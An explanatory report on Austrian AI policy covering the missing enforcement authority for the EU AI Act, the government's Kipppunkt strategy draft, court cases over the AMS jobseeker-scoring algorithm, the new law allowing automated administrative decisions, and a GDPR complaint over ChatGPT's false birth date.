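# Austria's AI policy: enforcing the EU AI Act and campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons

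## What is Austria's AI policy, and who makes it?

Austria campaigns at the United Nations for a binding ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. As of late November 2026, it had not named an authority to enforce the EU's AI Act, more than a year after the deadline. Different ministries, held by different parties, run the two efforts.

### The rules Austria works under

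The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI outright and sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in fields the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit, education or policing. Lighter disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026, requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines and deepfakes to be labelled. The Act applies directly to Austrian companies without an Austrian law, but each member state must handle most of the enforcement. By 2 August 2025 Austria had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems, receives complaints and acts against breaches, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems.

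The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers AI systems that process data about identifiable people. Whoever runs such a system needs a legal basis for it and has to tell people what happens to their data. Article 22 gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The practical difference in Austria is that the GDPR has an enforcer, the data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, DSB), which can investigate complaints, order an organisation to stop processing data, and impose fines. However, some breaches of the AI Act, such as a chatbot passing for a human, do not in themselves breach the GDPR.

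Neither law governs weapons, and the AI Act expressly exempts military systems. States discuss autonomous weapon systems in two forums with different voting rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty forum in Geneva that has dealt with the subject since 2014, decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In the UN General Assembly in New York, each state has one vote and resolutions pass by majority, first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. These resolutions do not bind states, but they can open treaty negotiations outside the CCW. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons came about this way, with Austria among its main sponsors, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

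### Who decides

The conservative ÖVP, the social democratic SPÖ and the liberal NEOS have governed Austria together since March 2025. The Chancellery of Christian Stocker (ÖVP) is responsible for domestic AI policy, and Alexander Pröll, also ÖVP, is its state secretary for digitalisation. The foreign ministry, held by NEOS, runs the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its state secretary, Sepp Schellhorn, hosted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, in June 2026, according to Vindobona's *Vienna is to be Promoted by the UN* (2026). The SPÖ holds the innovation ministry, the successor to the ministry that began Austria's AI policy in 2017.

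A state secretary in Austria is a junior member of government who is attached to a minister's ministry and has no vote in cabinet. Pröll can give speeches and draft bills, but he needs the agreement of the other two coalition parties for anything binding. On 21 November 2026 he told Austrian radio that he expected a complaints office for AI by the end of the year and was still in "intensive negotiations" with those parties (News.at, *Pröll*, 2026).

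The other important agency besides the DSB is RTR, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Its AI Service Desk provides information and advice on the AI Act but cannot enforce it.

The government also uses AI. In March 2026 officials met in the town of Tulln to plan the next steps of "Public AI", a programme to bring AI into the federal administration. Digital Austria's *Ergebnispapier des KI-Konklaves 2026* (2026) sets out the results. In October Süleyman Zorba, digital spokesman of the opposition Greens, objected that the government was rolling out a chatbot called GovGPT, and AI in its electronic filing system, while no independent body checked either. His statement, APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026), is a party press release and partisan in tone, but the objection is fair, because the government has yet to appoint the supervisor that will oversee it along with other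 users of AI.

### The council and the first strategy, 2017–2024

Austria's first AI body was the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. The transport and innovation ministry presented it in August 2017 at the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in the Tyrol, and it was formally established on 24 October. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science and organisation at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, chaired the council (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, Innovation und Technologie, 2017). Her appointment fits the worries of the time, which were more about robots and jobs than language models. The minister who created the council had left office by the end of that year.

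The council's nine members published their white paper, *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten* ("shaping Austria's future positively with robotics and artificial intelligence"), in November 2018. It recommended weighing the benefits and risks for society and having the state steer the technology through a national strategy instead of reacting to it. The council could only advise, so the paper did not bind the government, and it came with no funding. The council did not last, and in 2024 the government set up a new eleven-member AI Advisory Board at RTR. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence. From a Human Perspective*, on the government's portal, describes the board as "one of the first committees in Europe" to advise on the AI Act. Köszegi is the only person who sat on both bodies.

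The strategy took longer than planned. Austria was already presenting it by name to a UN commission in May 2019 (Austria, 2019). The government then collapsed and a pandemic followed. A coalition of the ÖVP and the Greens published "Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030" (AIM AT 2030) in the summer of 2021.

More than 160 experts contributed to the text, which appeared as BMK's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) (BMK was the climate and innovation ministry). It has three goals:

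- a broad use of AI for the common good, based on fundamental rights and the coming EU law
- a position for Austria as a place of AI research and innovation in selected fields
- the competitiveness of the Austrian economy

Thirteen fields of action fall under these. Six concern trustworthy AI, including ethics, law, work and security. The other seven concern what the ministries called the AI ecosystem: data, research, infrastructure, training, business, finance and public administration. An annex covers areas of application, beginning with climate protection and including farming and the arts.

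Much of this is a statement of intent, but a few commitments are specific enough to hold later governments to. Margarete Schramböck (ÖVP), then the economics and digital minister, wrote in the preface that machines may support administrative decisions that directly affect people, but that humans must always make the decisions. She also backed the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, then a few months old, and promised that Austria would take an active part in negotiating it. The government also undertook to help strengthen international law for the digital sphere, including humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war.

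The strategy's weak point was its funding. "Provide financing" was one of the 13 fields, but the strategy had no dedicated budget, and its measures depended on what ministries could find in existing programmes. The ministries called the document "agile", meaning open to constant revision. This was sensible for a fast-moving technology but made it hard to say when the government had failed to deliver. Only three years later did BMK's implementation plan, *Umsetzungsplan 2024* (2024), add a chapter on monitoring and measuring success. FORWIT, the council that advises the federal government on research and technology, has since judged that Austria has little presence in AI development. It recommends a national competence centre with deep technical expertise and powerful shared hardware, which suggests that the strategy's fields on research and infrastructure had not produced one.

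### The Kipppunkt agenda of November 2026

On 14 September 2026 Stocker instructed Pröll to write a replacement for AIM AT 2030, the strategy that the Green minister Leonore Gewessler had put out in 2021. Zorba, also of the Greens, complained the same day in APA-OTS's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026) that the order came without a timetable or a budget. Pröll presented the first result on 19 November to about 300 guests in the National Library. The title, "Kipppunkt", is German for tipping point and contains KI, the German abbreviation for AI.

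The Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) describes its *KI-Agenda* (2026) as a "political discussion draft" whose measures are partly existing initiatives, partly new proposals and partly questions still to examine. It again sets three goals, that Austria should remain able to act, prosperous and humane, and it covers 15 fields of action, from computing infrastructure and national security to schools and the arts. Citizens, companies and local governments can comment online. The government will evaluate the responses and settle the legal and financial questions from spring 2027, and it aims to finish the strategy in the first half of that year.

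Most attention went to the proposal to put a principle into the federal constitution: "Technological progress must serve people." It would be a *Staatsziel*, a state objective, which guides the state but as a rule gives citizens no rights they can enforce in court. The exact wording and legal effect are still open, as is whether it can pass. A constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the votes in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, and the coalition holds 110 of 183 seats. With everyone present it would be 12 votes short and would need either the Greens or the far-right FPÖ, neither of which has been friendly. The FPÖ's leader, Herbert Kickl, attacked Pröll over the use of AI in preparing the agenda, as Heute's *Kickl wirft ihm KI-Einsatz vor* (2026) reported, and the Greens responded to the speech by asking for an AI authority.

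Pröll's other large proposals depend on foreign partners. The Chancellery's press release, APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), describes a "European Community for Computing Power", modelled on the coal and steel community of the 1950s, in which states would pool part of their computing capacity and invest together. Austria is still looking for members. An initiative with Germany aims to bring TikTok's European business into European hands.

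The third such proposal is an international AI centre in Vienna under the United Nations. Pröll introduced it in late October 2026 at an online meeting that Finland and Norway had convened on controlling the most capable AI models. The Chancellery names two Vienna bodies as templates, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the commission preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty. The centre could pool expertise on AI model evaluation, standards and confidence-building between states. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work behind modern machine learning, met Stocker and Pröll in Vienna that week and welcomed the plan. But the UN has not made any decision, and the costs and timetable are open, according to News.at's *Warum ausgerechnet KI-Pionier Geoffrey Hinton Österreichs Plan für Wien unterstützt* (2026).

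The comparison with the nuclear bodies is weaker than it sounds. Inspectors from the atomic energy agency check whether states keep to limits they have accepted, and the test ban commission runs a network of sensors to detect forbidden explosions. Pröll said in November that the Vienna centre was expressly not about new bans or additional regulation. With no rules to verify, it would be closer to a scientific panel, which may well be more achievable. At the October meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued for practical cooperation, such as exchanging information on serious AI incidents, before anyone builds new institutions. Austria is therefore asking for a binding ban on autonomous weapons while promising that its centre, which covers AI in general, will not bring new bans.

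The agenda so far commits the state to little beyond a consultation and a date for the next document. Alex Januschewsky, a consultant who advises small firms on the AI Act, found no budget figure for any measure, no responsible ministry for each field and no measurable targets in the text or the press release. Januschewsky (2026), in *KI-Strategie Österreich*, also observes that the agenda omits the one AI task Austria has to complete by itself, naming the authority. The source is a critic's blog, and a discussion draft arguably need not include budgets, although AIM AT 2030 had also left funding for later. The industry federation and the association of municipalities both praised the plans, according to Leadersnet's *Prölls KI-Rede enthielt weitreichende Pläne für den Wirtschaftsstandort* (2026).

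### Digital humanism and the research base

The idea that technology must serve people has a history in Vienna. In spring 2019 the computer scientist Hannes Werthner brought together researchers from several disciplines at TU Wien, and in May they published the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism. They demanded that digital technology promote democracy and inclusion, that regulators act against technology monopolies, and that humans continue to make decisions that can affect human rights. They also wanted computer science and its social effects taught together from an early age. The clearest signs of the manifesto's influence on policy are modest. Vienna's science fund started a funding line for research on digital humanism, and in 2021 the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia adopted a joint declaration on the subject. Schramböck's rule about human decisions in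 the administration matches one of the manifesto's demands, but this is weak evidence of influence because the GDPR already contained a version of the rule. Pröll's constitutional principle is also weak evidence, since the Chancellery cites Immanuel Kant for it.

Austria's research is stronger than its AI industry. The Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), outside Vienna, has well-regarded machine learning groups, and Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz employs Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of long short-term memory (LSTM), one of the most widely used neural networks before the current generation. Earlier networks that read a sequence step by step had trouble learning from its beginning, because the error signal used to train them shrank at every step back in time. Hochreiter analysed the problem in a 1991 thesis in Munich and solved it with Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997. An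 LSTM has a memory cell that carries its content from step to step by addition, which keeps the error signal from fading, and learned "gates" control what enters and leaves the cell. Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, displaced LSTM after 2017. In 2024 Hochreiter's group responded with xLSTM, which has a larger memory and more flexible gates. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of a text, whereas the computation for a standard transformer's attention mechanism grows with the square of the length.

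The Linz company NXAI, founded to commercialise xLSTM, started with private money from the holding company of the motorcycle industrialist Stefan Pierer. It has released a language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the leading laboratories. In 2025 it released TiRex, a compact model that forecasts time series such as energy demand or machine readings. Such industrial uses are close to what Pröll calls "Physical AI", meaning AI built into machines and factories. The Kipppunkt agenda proposes a national mission for it. Keeping AI talent in Austria was one of the topics when Hinton, Stocker and Pröll met in October with Peter Steinberger, the Austrian developer known for the AI agent project OpenClaw. Steinberger now works for OpenAI.

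## Why does Austria have no authority to enforce the AI Act?

The three governing parties have not agreed on which body should enforce the Act, and the law that would appoint one has not reached parliament. According to News.at, Alexander Pröll admitted on 21 November 2026 that there had been different views on the "basic structure". The government has had a draft law since at least June 2026.

### What the Act requires of Austria

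Article 70 of the AI Act required Austria to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by August 2025, but Austria missed the deadline. A market surveillance authority must also serve as the country's central contact point, according to the German government's own bill to the Bundestag. The authorities must be independent of the companies they supervise, and the state must report to the European Commission on their money and staff.

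Article 74(8) requires the data protection authority, or a body that meets the same standards of independence, to supervise high-risk systems in policing, migration and border control, the courts and elections. By default, the financial supervisor oversees AI that banks use in their financial services. A government that wants one authority for everything therefore has to work around the way the Act divides supervision.

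Article 99 of the Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state had to add its own rules on penalties by August 2025, and Austria has not done so.

Article 57 of the AI Act requires a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment where companies can test new AI systems before selling them. In February, *Weißbuch* (Grünwald, 2026) devoted 43 pages to the legal basis and governance of an Austrian sandbox. On 2 June, in reply to 15 questions on the Act from Süleyman Zorba of the Greens, Chancellor Stocker reported preparatory work on the sandbox but could not name a host, budget or timetable for it (Stocker, 2026).

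Since November 2024, the Austrian government has been naming public bodies that protect fundamental rights and can, under Article 77, obtain the documentation the Act requires companies to keep. But in July 2026 the EU changed the rules so that these bodies must send their requests to the market surveillance authority, and Austria does not have one. The bodies can still approach companies directly where other laws allow it. The Act's main documentation duties, those for high-risk systems, also do not apply yet, so the damage is probably small for now.

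### The dates after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several deadlines and took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for naming authorities and setting penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
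| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child abuse material; generators already on the market before August must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 August 2027 | Each state needs a working test environment (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit (previously 2 August 2026) |
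| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The amending regulation cites the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" and missing technical standards as reasons for postponing the high-risk requirements. The postponement makes Austria's lack of an enforcement authority somewhat less urgent, because employers' hiring software, for example, does not have to meet those requirements for another year. But the bans and disclosure duties already apply, and no Austrian authority can enforce them.

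### Advice without powers

Parliament created the AI Service Desk in early 2024 by amending the laws on media and telecommunications regulation. RTR describes the desk as a "point of contact and information hub". Its staff explain the rules on developing and using AI, organise events and studies, and help media companies use AI responsibly. They also support the AI Advisory Board, which advises both the desk and the federal government.

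Neither body can demand documents from a company, order it to withdraw a system, or fine it. In an October release on APA-OTS, Zorba complained that companies lack a reliable point of contact. This is a little unfair, since the desk exists for that purpose. But its advice does not bind any future authority, so a company that follows it still carries the legal risk.

### Who should be the authority?

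Pröll did not say which party holds which view. The existing bodies and the Act suggest four options. The arguments for and against these options are mostly inferences from the law, except where a politician has commented on them.

Giving RTR the powers it lacks seems the quickest solution. It already employs people who know the Act and, as a telecommunications regulator, is used to dealing with large companies. However, it would then have to enforce the Act against firms that its own desk has advised. The DSB would also have to oversee systems used by the police and the courts, unless RTR were guaranteed equal independence.

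The DSB has handled complaints and fines under the GDPR. Stocker cited Article 74(8) in his answer to parliament, so the DSB or a similar body will probably have a role in any enforcement model. The cover of the DSB's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), lists artificial intelligence alongside data protection, freedom of information, political advertising and platform work. An authority with that many subjects may struggle to take on another large one. Much of the AI Act also concerns accuracy, robustness and technical documentation, which are closer to product safety than to data protection.

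Stocker himself called the Act a product safety law that supplements existing supervision without replacing it. That fits a third model, in which each sector's regulator checks the AI in its own field. The regulators would know their industries, but a company selling one system to banks, hospitals and employers might face several of them. Pröll objects to such overlap and said he did not want "hundreds of authorities" arguing over who is responsible, which exaggerates the number but describes a real problem.

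NEOS, through its digital spokeswoman Ines Holzegger, called for a single digital authority that would combine the main powers in the field and act as a one-stop shop. This would address Pröll's objection most thoroughly, but it would probably also take the longest. The coalition would have to reorganise existing regulators as well as implement the AI Act, and any merger would have to preserve the DSB's independence, which EU law protects.

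### Why has it taken so long?

In June Stocker wrote that a draft implementing law, including rules on penalties, was "in coordination". Officials had prepared it with the ministries concerned and with possible future authorities. Zorba had asked why the government missed the deadline, but Stocker put that question in a group of eight and did not answer it. He gave no budget or staff figures, because talks on the law and the federal budget were still under way. Vice-Chancellor Andreas Babler (SPÖ), the minister for media, received the same 15 questions. Babler (2026) replied in one sentence that his ministry was not responsible for implementing the Act.

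At the end of July the Greens were still waiting for a government bill and a date for the public consultation. In a release on APA-OTS, they blamed a year of "quarrels over responsibility". By November the draft was in "political coordination", which suggests that the ministries had largely finished the technical work and the parties had not yet decided.

Disagreement over the structure is therefore the best-supported explanation. Pröll has an interest in spreading the blame to the other parties, but the Greens, who have no reason to help him, had also blamed this disagreement. Austrian cabinets decide unanimously, so any of the three parties can hold up a bill. Stocker mentioned the budget and the prospect of later EU deadlines, and both may have added to the delay, but nobody in government has named either as the cause. A late start also explains part of the delay. The coalition took office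 only five months before the deadline, and the Greens themselves had governed with the ÖVP for the first seven months after the Act entered into force.

Pröll's target is the end of 2026, but Austria is unlikely to have an authority that can take complaints before spring 2027. Even if the parties agree in December, a government bill normally goes through about six weeks of consultation before the cabinet sends it to parliament. Pröll spoke of a "complaints office" but also of "the authority", so he presumably means a body with full powers. An office that only collects complaints would not satisfy Article 70.

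### The SOS Mitmensch complaint

In early October 2026 SOS Mitmensch, a human rights organisation in Vienna, tried to file a complaint about deepfakes that lacked a proper label. According to its *Wo bleibt die KI-Beschwerdestelle, Herr Staatssekretär Pröll?* (2026), the AI Service Desk replied that Austria was behind with the Act and had no complaints office. When SOS Mitmensch asked State Secretary Pröll's office about this, the office pointed to the draft law and would not give a date, citing ongoing talks.

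If Austria had had an authority in place, SOS Mitmensch could have complained to it under Article 85, which gives that right to any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach. The authority would first have had to find out who made the deepfakes. Article 50 requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose that they are artificial, but the Act does not cover people who use AI in a purely private capacity. The makers of image and video generators must also put a machine-readable mark in the output. If their product was on the market before August, they had until 2 December to comply.

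So the organisation's statement that the law has banned spreading inadequately labelled deepfakes since August is too broad, and an authority might have rejected part of its complaint. The press release does not identify who was behind the images and videos. If a company or a campaign group had published them, the authority could have demanded information, ordered a label and imposed a fine, but nobody examined the complaint.

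### What applies without an Austrian authority

Companies in Austria still have to obey the AI Act. Anyone who runs a banned system or passes off a chatbot as a person is breaking the law today. Competitors and consumer associations may be able to sue over such breaches in the civil courts, and the GDPR covers some of the same conduct (the next section deals with the DSB's record on AI). Even after Austria passes its enforcement law, breaches that ended before it took effect will probably go unpunished, because Austrian administrative law allows a penalty only if it was in force when the offence took place.

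The same duties apply to the government. In August, the Chancellery introduced a uniform AI label for the federal administration, starting with a chatbot called "ida", according to its press release. Stocker argued that AI in the administration must be overseen only in certain risk categories, and that the responsible bodies check their own projects in several phases. He is right that most office software is not high-risk, but the bans and disclosure duties apply to other systems too, and for now only the ministries themselves check whether they comply.

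The Commission can itself enforce part of the Act through its AI Office. It alone supervises general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Since the July amendments, it is also solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order changes, impose fines, and add penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. People can complain to it about these systems.

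This does not make up for Austria's lack of an authority, because the AI Office's exclusive powers cover only the providers of such systems and users in the same corporate group. If an Austrian firm publishes an unlabelled deepfake made with an American generator, enforcement still falls to an Austrian authority. National authorities can also request that the AI Office investigate a provider, and it must answer within four months, but Austria has no authority that could make the request.

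The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a late member state. It sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes the state to the EU's Court of Justice. The court can impose a fine in its first judgment if a state fails to report how it has transposed a directive. Because the AI Act is a regulation, the Commission would have to win a first case and then return to court for a fine if Austria ignored the judgment. In May 2025 the Commission took five states to court under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because they had not named an authority or had not given it the necessary powers. That was about 15 months after the deadline, a point Austria reached with the AI Act in November 2026. A fine is possible, but the process is so slow that the coalition can expect to settle its dispute long before one is imposed.

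### How Germany solved the same problem

Germany was also late. Its implementing law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (2026), took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline and four days before the disclosure duties began to apply. It contains the national rules on fines and makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority wherever the law names no other body. The Bundesnetzagentur regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways, so it is the nearest German equivalent of RTR.

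The German government combined a central body with many separate authorities. Its February draft left existing regulators in charge of their sectors, such as the financial supervisor BaFin for AI in finance, according to the industry association KI-Verband's summary, *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026). Authorities in the 16 federal states were to keep education and social affairs. The draft also set up a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which gives companies and citizens a central contact point but does not remove the overlaps that worry Pröll.

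An Austrian version could make RTR the default authority, give the DSB the fields in Article 74(8) and leave banks to the financial supervisor. It would be simpler than the German one because it would have fewer regional authorities to accommodate. It would not create the single authority that NEOS wants, but a later government could merge the parts.

The German timetable also weakens the excuse of a late start. Friedrich Merz's coalition took office in May 2025, two months after Austria's. Its cabinet adopted the bill on 10 February 2026, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, had approved it by mid-July, after an attempt to send it to mediation failed (Pappelbaum, 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*).

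## What has data protection law achieved against AI systems?

The GDPR has stopped one large system in Austria, a program for sorting jobseekers by their chances of finding work. A court annulled the ban on the program five years later, but it no longer existed by then. Complaints against ChatGPT are still undecided. A campaign against Meta delayed the company's AI training in Europe by about eleven months.

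### How the jobseeker model worked

The public employment service (Arbeitsmarktservice, AMS) started developing the system in 2016 and wanted all its advisers to use it from January 2021. It was officially called AMAS, but most Austrians know it as the "AMS algorithm". A Vienna research firm, Synthesis, built the statistical model. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) explains the method.

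The model estimated two probabilities for each jobseeker. The short-term one was the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and people who scored above 66% went into the high group. The long-term one was the chance of at least 180 days of work within two years, and people who scored below 25% went into the low group. The AMS planned to concentrate its expensive training on everyone else, the middle group, because in its experience such courses did little for the other two.

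Both estimates came from logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a weight for each characteristic and converts the sum, *x*, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−x). Synthesis calculated the weights from past cases. The formula it published is for the short-term chance at the start of a spell of unemployment. It begins with a constant of 0.10, and these are some of the weights:

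| Characteristic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Care duties (counted only for women) | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| In work for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Registered with the AMS in one of the past four years | +0.65 |

The last weight looks odd, since earlier unemployment improves the score. It probably picks out seasonal workers, whom employers tend to rehire.

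A 35-year-old Austrian man with an apprenticeship and a steady record in a service job lives in the strongest type of regional labour market and has been unemployed once before, briefly. His score is 0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.90, which gives a 71% chance and puts him in the high group. Having children would not change his score. A woman with the same record and a child to look after would score 0.29 lower, at 0.61. That gives 65%, just under the threshold, so she would almost certainly be in the middle group.

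Under the AMS's plan, she would then have had better access to training than he would. The weights became a problem lower on the scale, where several add up. If the same woman were over 50 and had a health impairment, her short-term chance would be 35%. The published formula cannot show who would have ended up in the low group, because that depended on the long-term estimate.

### The AMS and its critics

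The weight for women caused much of the public anger. The AMS replied that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The head of the AMS said the model ignored fathers' care duties because these hardly affected men's prospects in the data. In a reply published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, the AMS added that work history influenced the result most. It also reported that advisers judged jobseekers more pessimistically than the software did.

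Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, accept that the data reflect real disadvantages but object to using them to ration help. People with a poor forecast would get less support and might stay out of work longer as a result, and their records would feed into the next version of the model. The researchers also point out that the AMS may collect data on how employers hire but used none of it in the model. Discrimination by employers therefore appeared as a weakness of the jobseeker.

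They also found the accuracy figures incomplete. In Synthesis's tests, between 81% and 91% of the forecasts for the low group were right, depending on the model and the population, so between 9 and 19 of every 100 people in the group did find enough work. The figures do not show how many people the model wrongly left out of a group.

The argument about rationing is strong for the low group but weak for the middle group, which stood to gain. Allhutter and colleagues worked from documents, and the AMS never introduced the system nationwide, so nobody has measured whether the feedback loop would have occurred. Advisers could override the model, and people under 25 were to keep full support whatever their score.

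### Who makes the decision?

On 16 August 2020 the DSB banned the AMS from processing data with the system from January 2021 unless it had a proper legal basis by then. It reasoned that no law specifically authorised this kind of profiling and that the system amounted to an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 forbids purely automated decisions with serious effects unless a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards allows them, or the person has explicitly consented. The AMS argued that its advisers made the final decision. The DSB replied that only internal guidelines guaranteed this, and that busy advisers might simply adopt the score.

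The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020. Advisers had to discuss the score with the jobseeker and record any disagreement, and the AMS had trained them not to accept the score blindly. The DSB appealed.

While the appeal was pending, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Banks almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores. The court ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank's action depends heavily on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in people's legal protection, because the agency could say that it only prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain the score.

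Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, applied this to the AMS. It rejected the DSB's first reason because the law describes the AMS's tasks and the data it may use precisely enough and does not have to mention profiling. It was closer to the DSB on Article 22, which it found could apply even when an adviser had the final say, if the score in practice determined a jobseeker's group. In that case, the law on the employment service contained no exception that would allow the system. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not established how much the score influenced the decision.

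On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS. According to Eurofound (2025), the EU agency for research on working conditions, the court confirmed that advisers had kept full authority over the decision. The finding leaves some doubt, because the crucial question was how advisers would treat the score in daily work, and the system had never been in regular use.

The AMS gained little from winning because it had already deleted the system and its data in the autumn of 2020, losing most of an investment of about €2.5 million, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported. Its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out a revival and said that one would probably use AI today instead of regression. The ban therefore ended the system even though the AMS won in court. The 2023 ruling may matter more in the long run, since an Austrian employer or bank cannot avoid Article 22 just by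 having an employee sign off on a score.

### Official decisions without a human

Article 22 lets a state allow automated decisions by law, and Austria has begun to do so on a large scale. On 23 September 2026 the National Council amended the general law on administrative procedure with the votes of the three governing parties. Before the amendment, a human had to approve every *Bescheid*, the formal decision by which an Austrian authority grants, refuses or orders something. The amendment allows authorities to issue these decisions fully automatically, using either fixed rules or AI (Cornelißen 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). The upper house still had to agree, which observers regarded as a formality.

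Pröll named fee notices and general subsidies as examples. The law also allows "no-stop" procedures, in which an authority grants a benefit without an application because it already has the data, as Austria does with family allowance. Chatbots may help people file applications. Authorities can also automate some administrative fines.

The authority must keep a "determining influence" over the process. It must test the system before use, document the test, be able to trace how the system reaches its results, and check it while it runs. Staff must be able to stop a case and take it over as long as this is technically possible. Every automated decision must carry a label. Recipients can object to the decision within two weeks without giving reasons. It then lapses, and a human must make a new one. This right does not apply to the automated fines, for which the existing remedies remain.

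The coalition defends the law mainly on grounds of speed and convenience. Pröll said that technology should support the administration, not replace it, and Wolfgang Gerstl (ÖVP) promised that no decision would simply be left to an AI, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). But the law removes human approval of the individual decision, which is hard to reconcile with Gerstl's promise and departs from the rule about human decisions that Schramböck, also of the ÖVP, set out in the 2021 strategy.

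Markus Tschank of the FPÖ called the law too vague and today's AI models too prone to error. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens objected that ministries and authorities, not parliament, would choose which decisions to automate. He also asked who is responsible for mistakes, and criticised a rule that lets an authority cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months. Veit Dengler, an independent, supported automation but wanted the law to distinguish it from generative AI.

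Zorba's first point is the strongest. Germany allows a fully automated decision only if a specific law permits it and the official has no discretion. In Austria a ministerial regulation is enough, and the government's explanatory notes do not rule out automating discretionary decisions. The right to object is generous, but it helps only people who notice an error, and a family that receives too small a subsidy may never find out.

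The law would probably not have saved the AMS system, because it covers formal decisions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the AMS acts much like a private service provider when it advises jobseekers and draws up their support plans. But AI that decides on essential public benefits will count as high-risk under the AI Act, with strict requirements from December 2027.

### The wrong birthday

Most complaints about commercial AI in Austria come from noyb, a Vienna non-profit founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, whose earlier cases ended two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. In April 2024, noyb complained to the DSB about OpenAI on behalf of a public figure. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for this person instead of indicating that it lacked the information.

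The complaint summarised in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) relies on three articles of the GDPR. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, Article 16 gives people the right to have errors corrected, and Article 15 entitles them to know what data a company holds about them and where it came from. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking all information about them. According to noyb, OpenAI also disclosed nothing about the data it had processed or their sources.

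In an ordinary database, a clerk can correct a birthday by changing one field. A language model has no such field, because training adjusts billions of numbers so that the model predicts the next word well, and information about one person is spread across many of them. The right date may also be missing from the training data. When asked for a birthday, the model can still produce a date because a date is the likely continuation. Retraining the model for each correction would be very expensive, and methods for editing single facts can have side effects. Letting the chatbot search the web helps, but it doesn't change the underlying model.

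OpenAI has described factual accuracy in language models as "an area of active research". That is an honest description of the technology but a weak legal defence, because the GDPR has no exception for products that cannot comply. OpenAI could better argue that accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose of the data, and that a chatbot provides likely text rather than a register of facts. A regulator might then accept warnings and filters. That argument would not help with the request for access, which looks easier for noyb to win.

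No regulator has decided the complaint yet. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cross-border cases. For OpenAI, that country is Ireland. noyb asked the DSB not to apply this rule. The DSB first tried to arrange a settlement, then concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the case reached the complaints unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025 and was still pending near the end of that year. So far the complaint has produced only a late reply to the access request, and noyb considers that reply incomplete.

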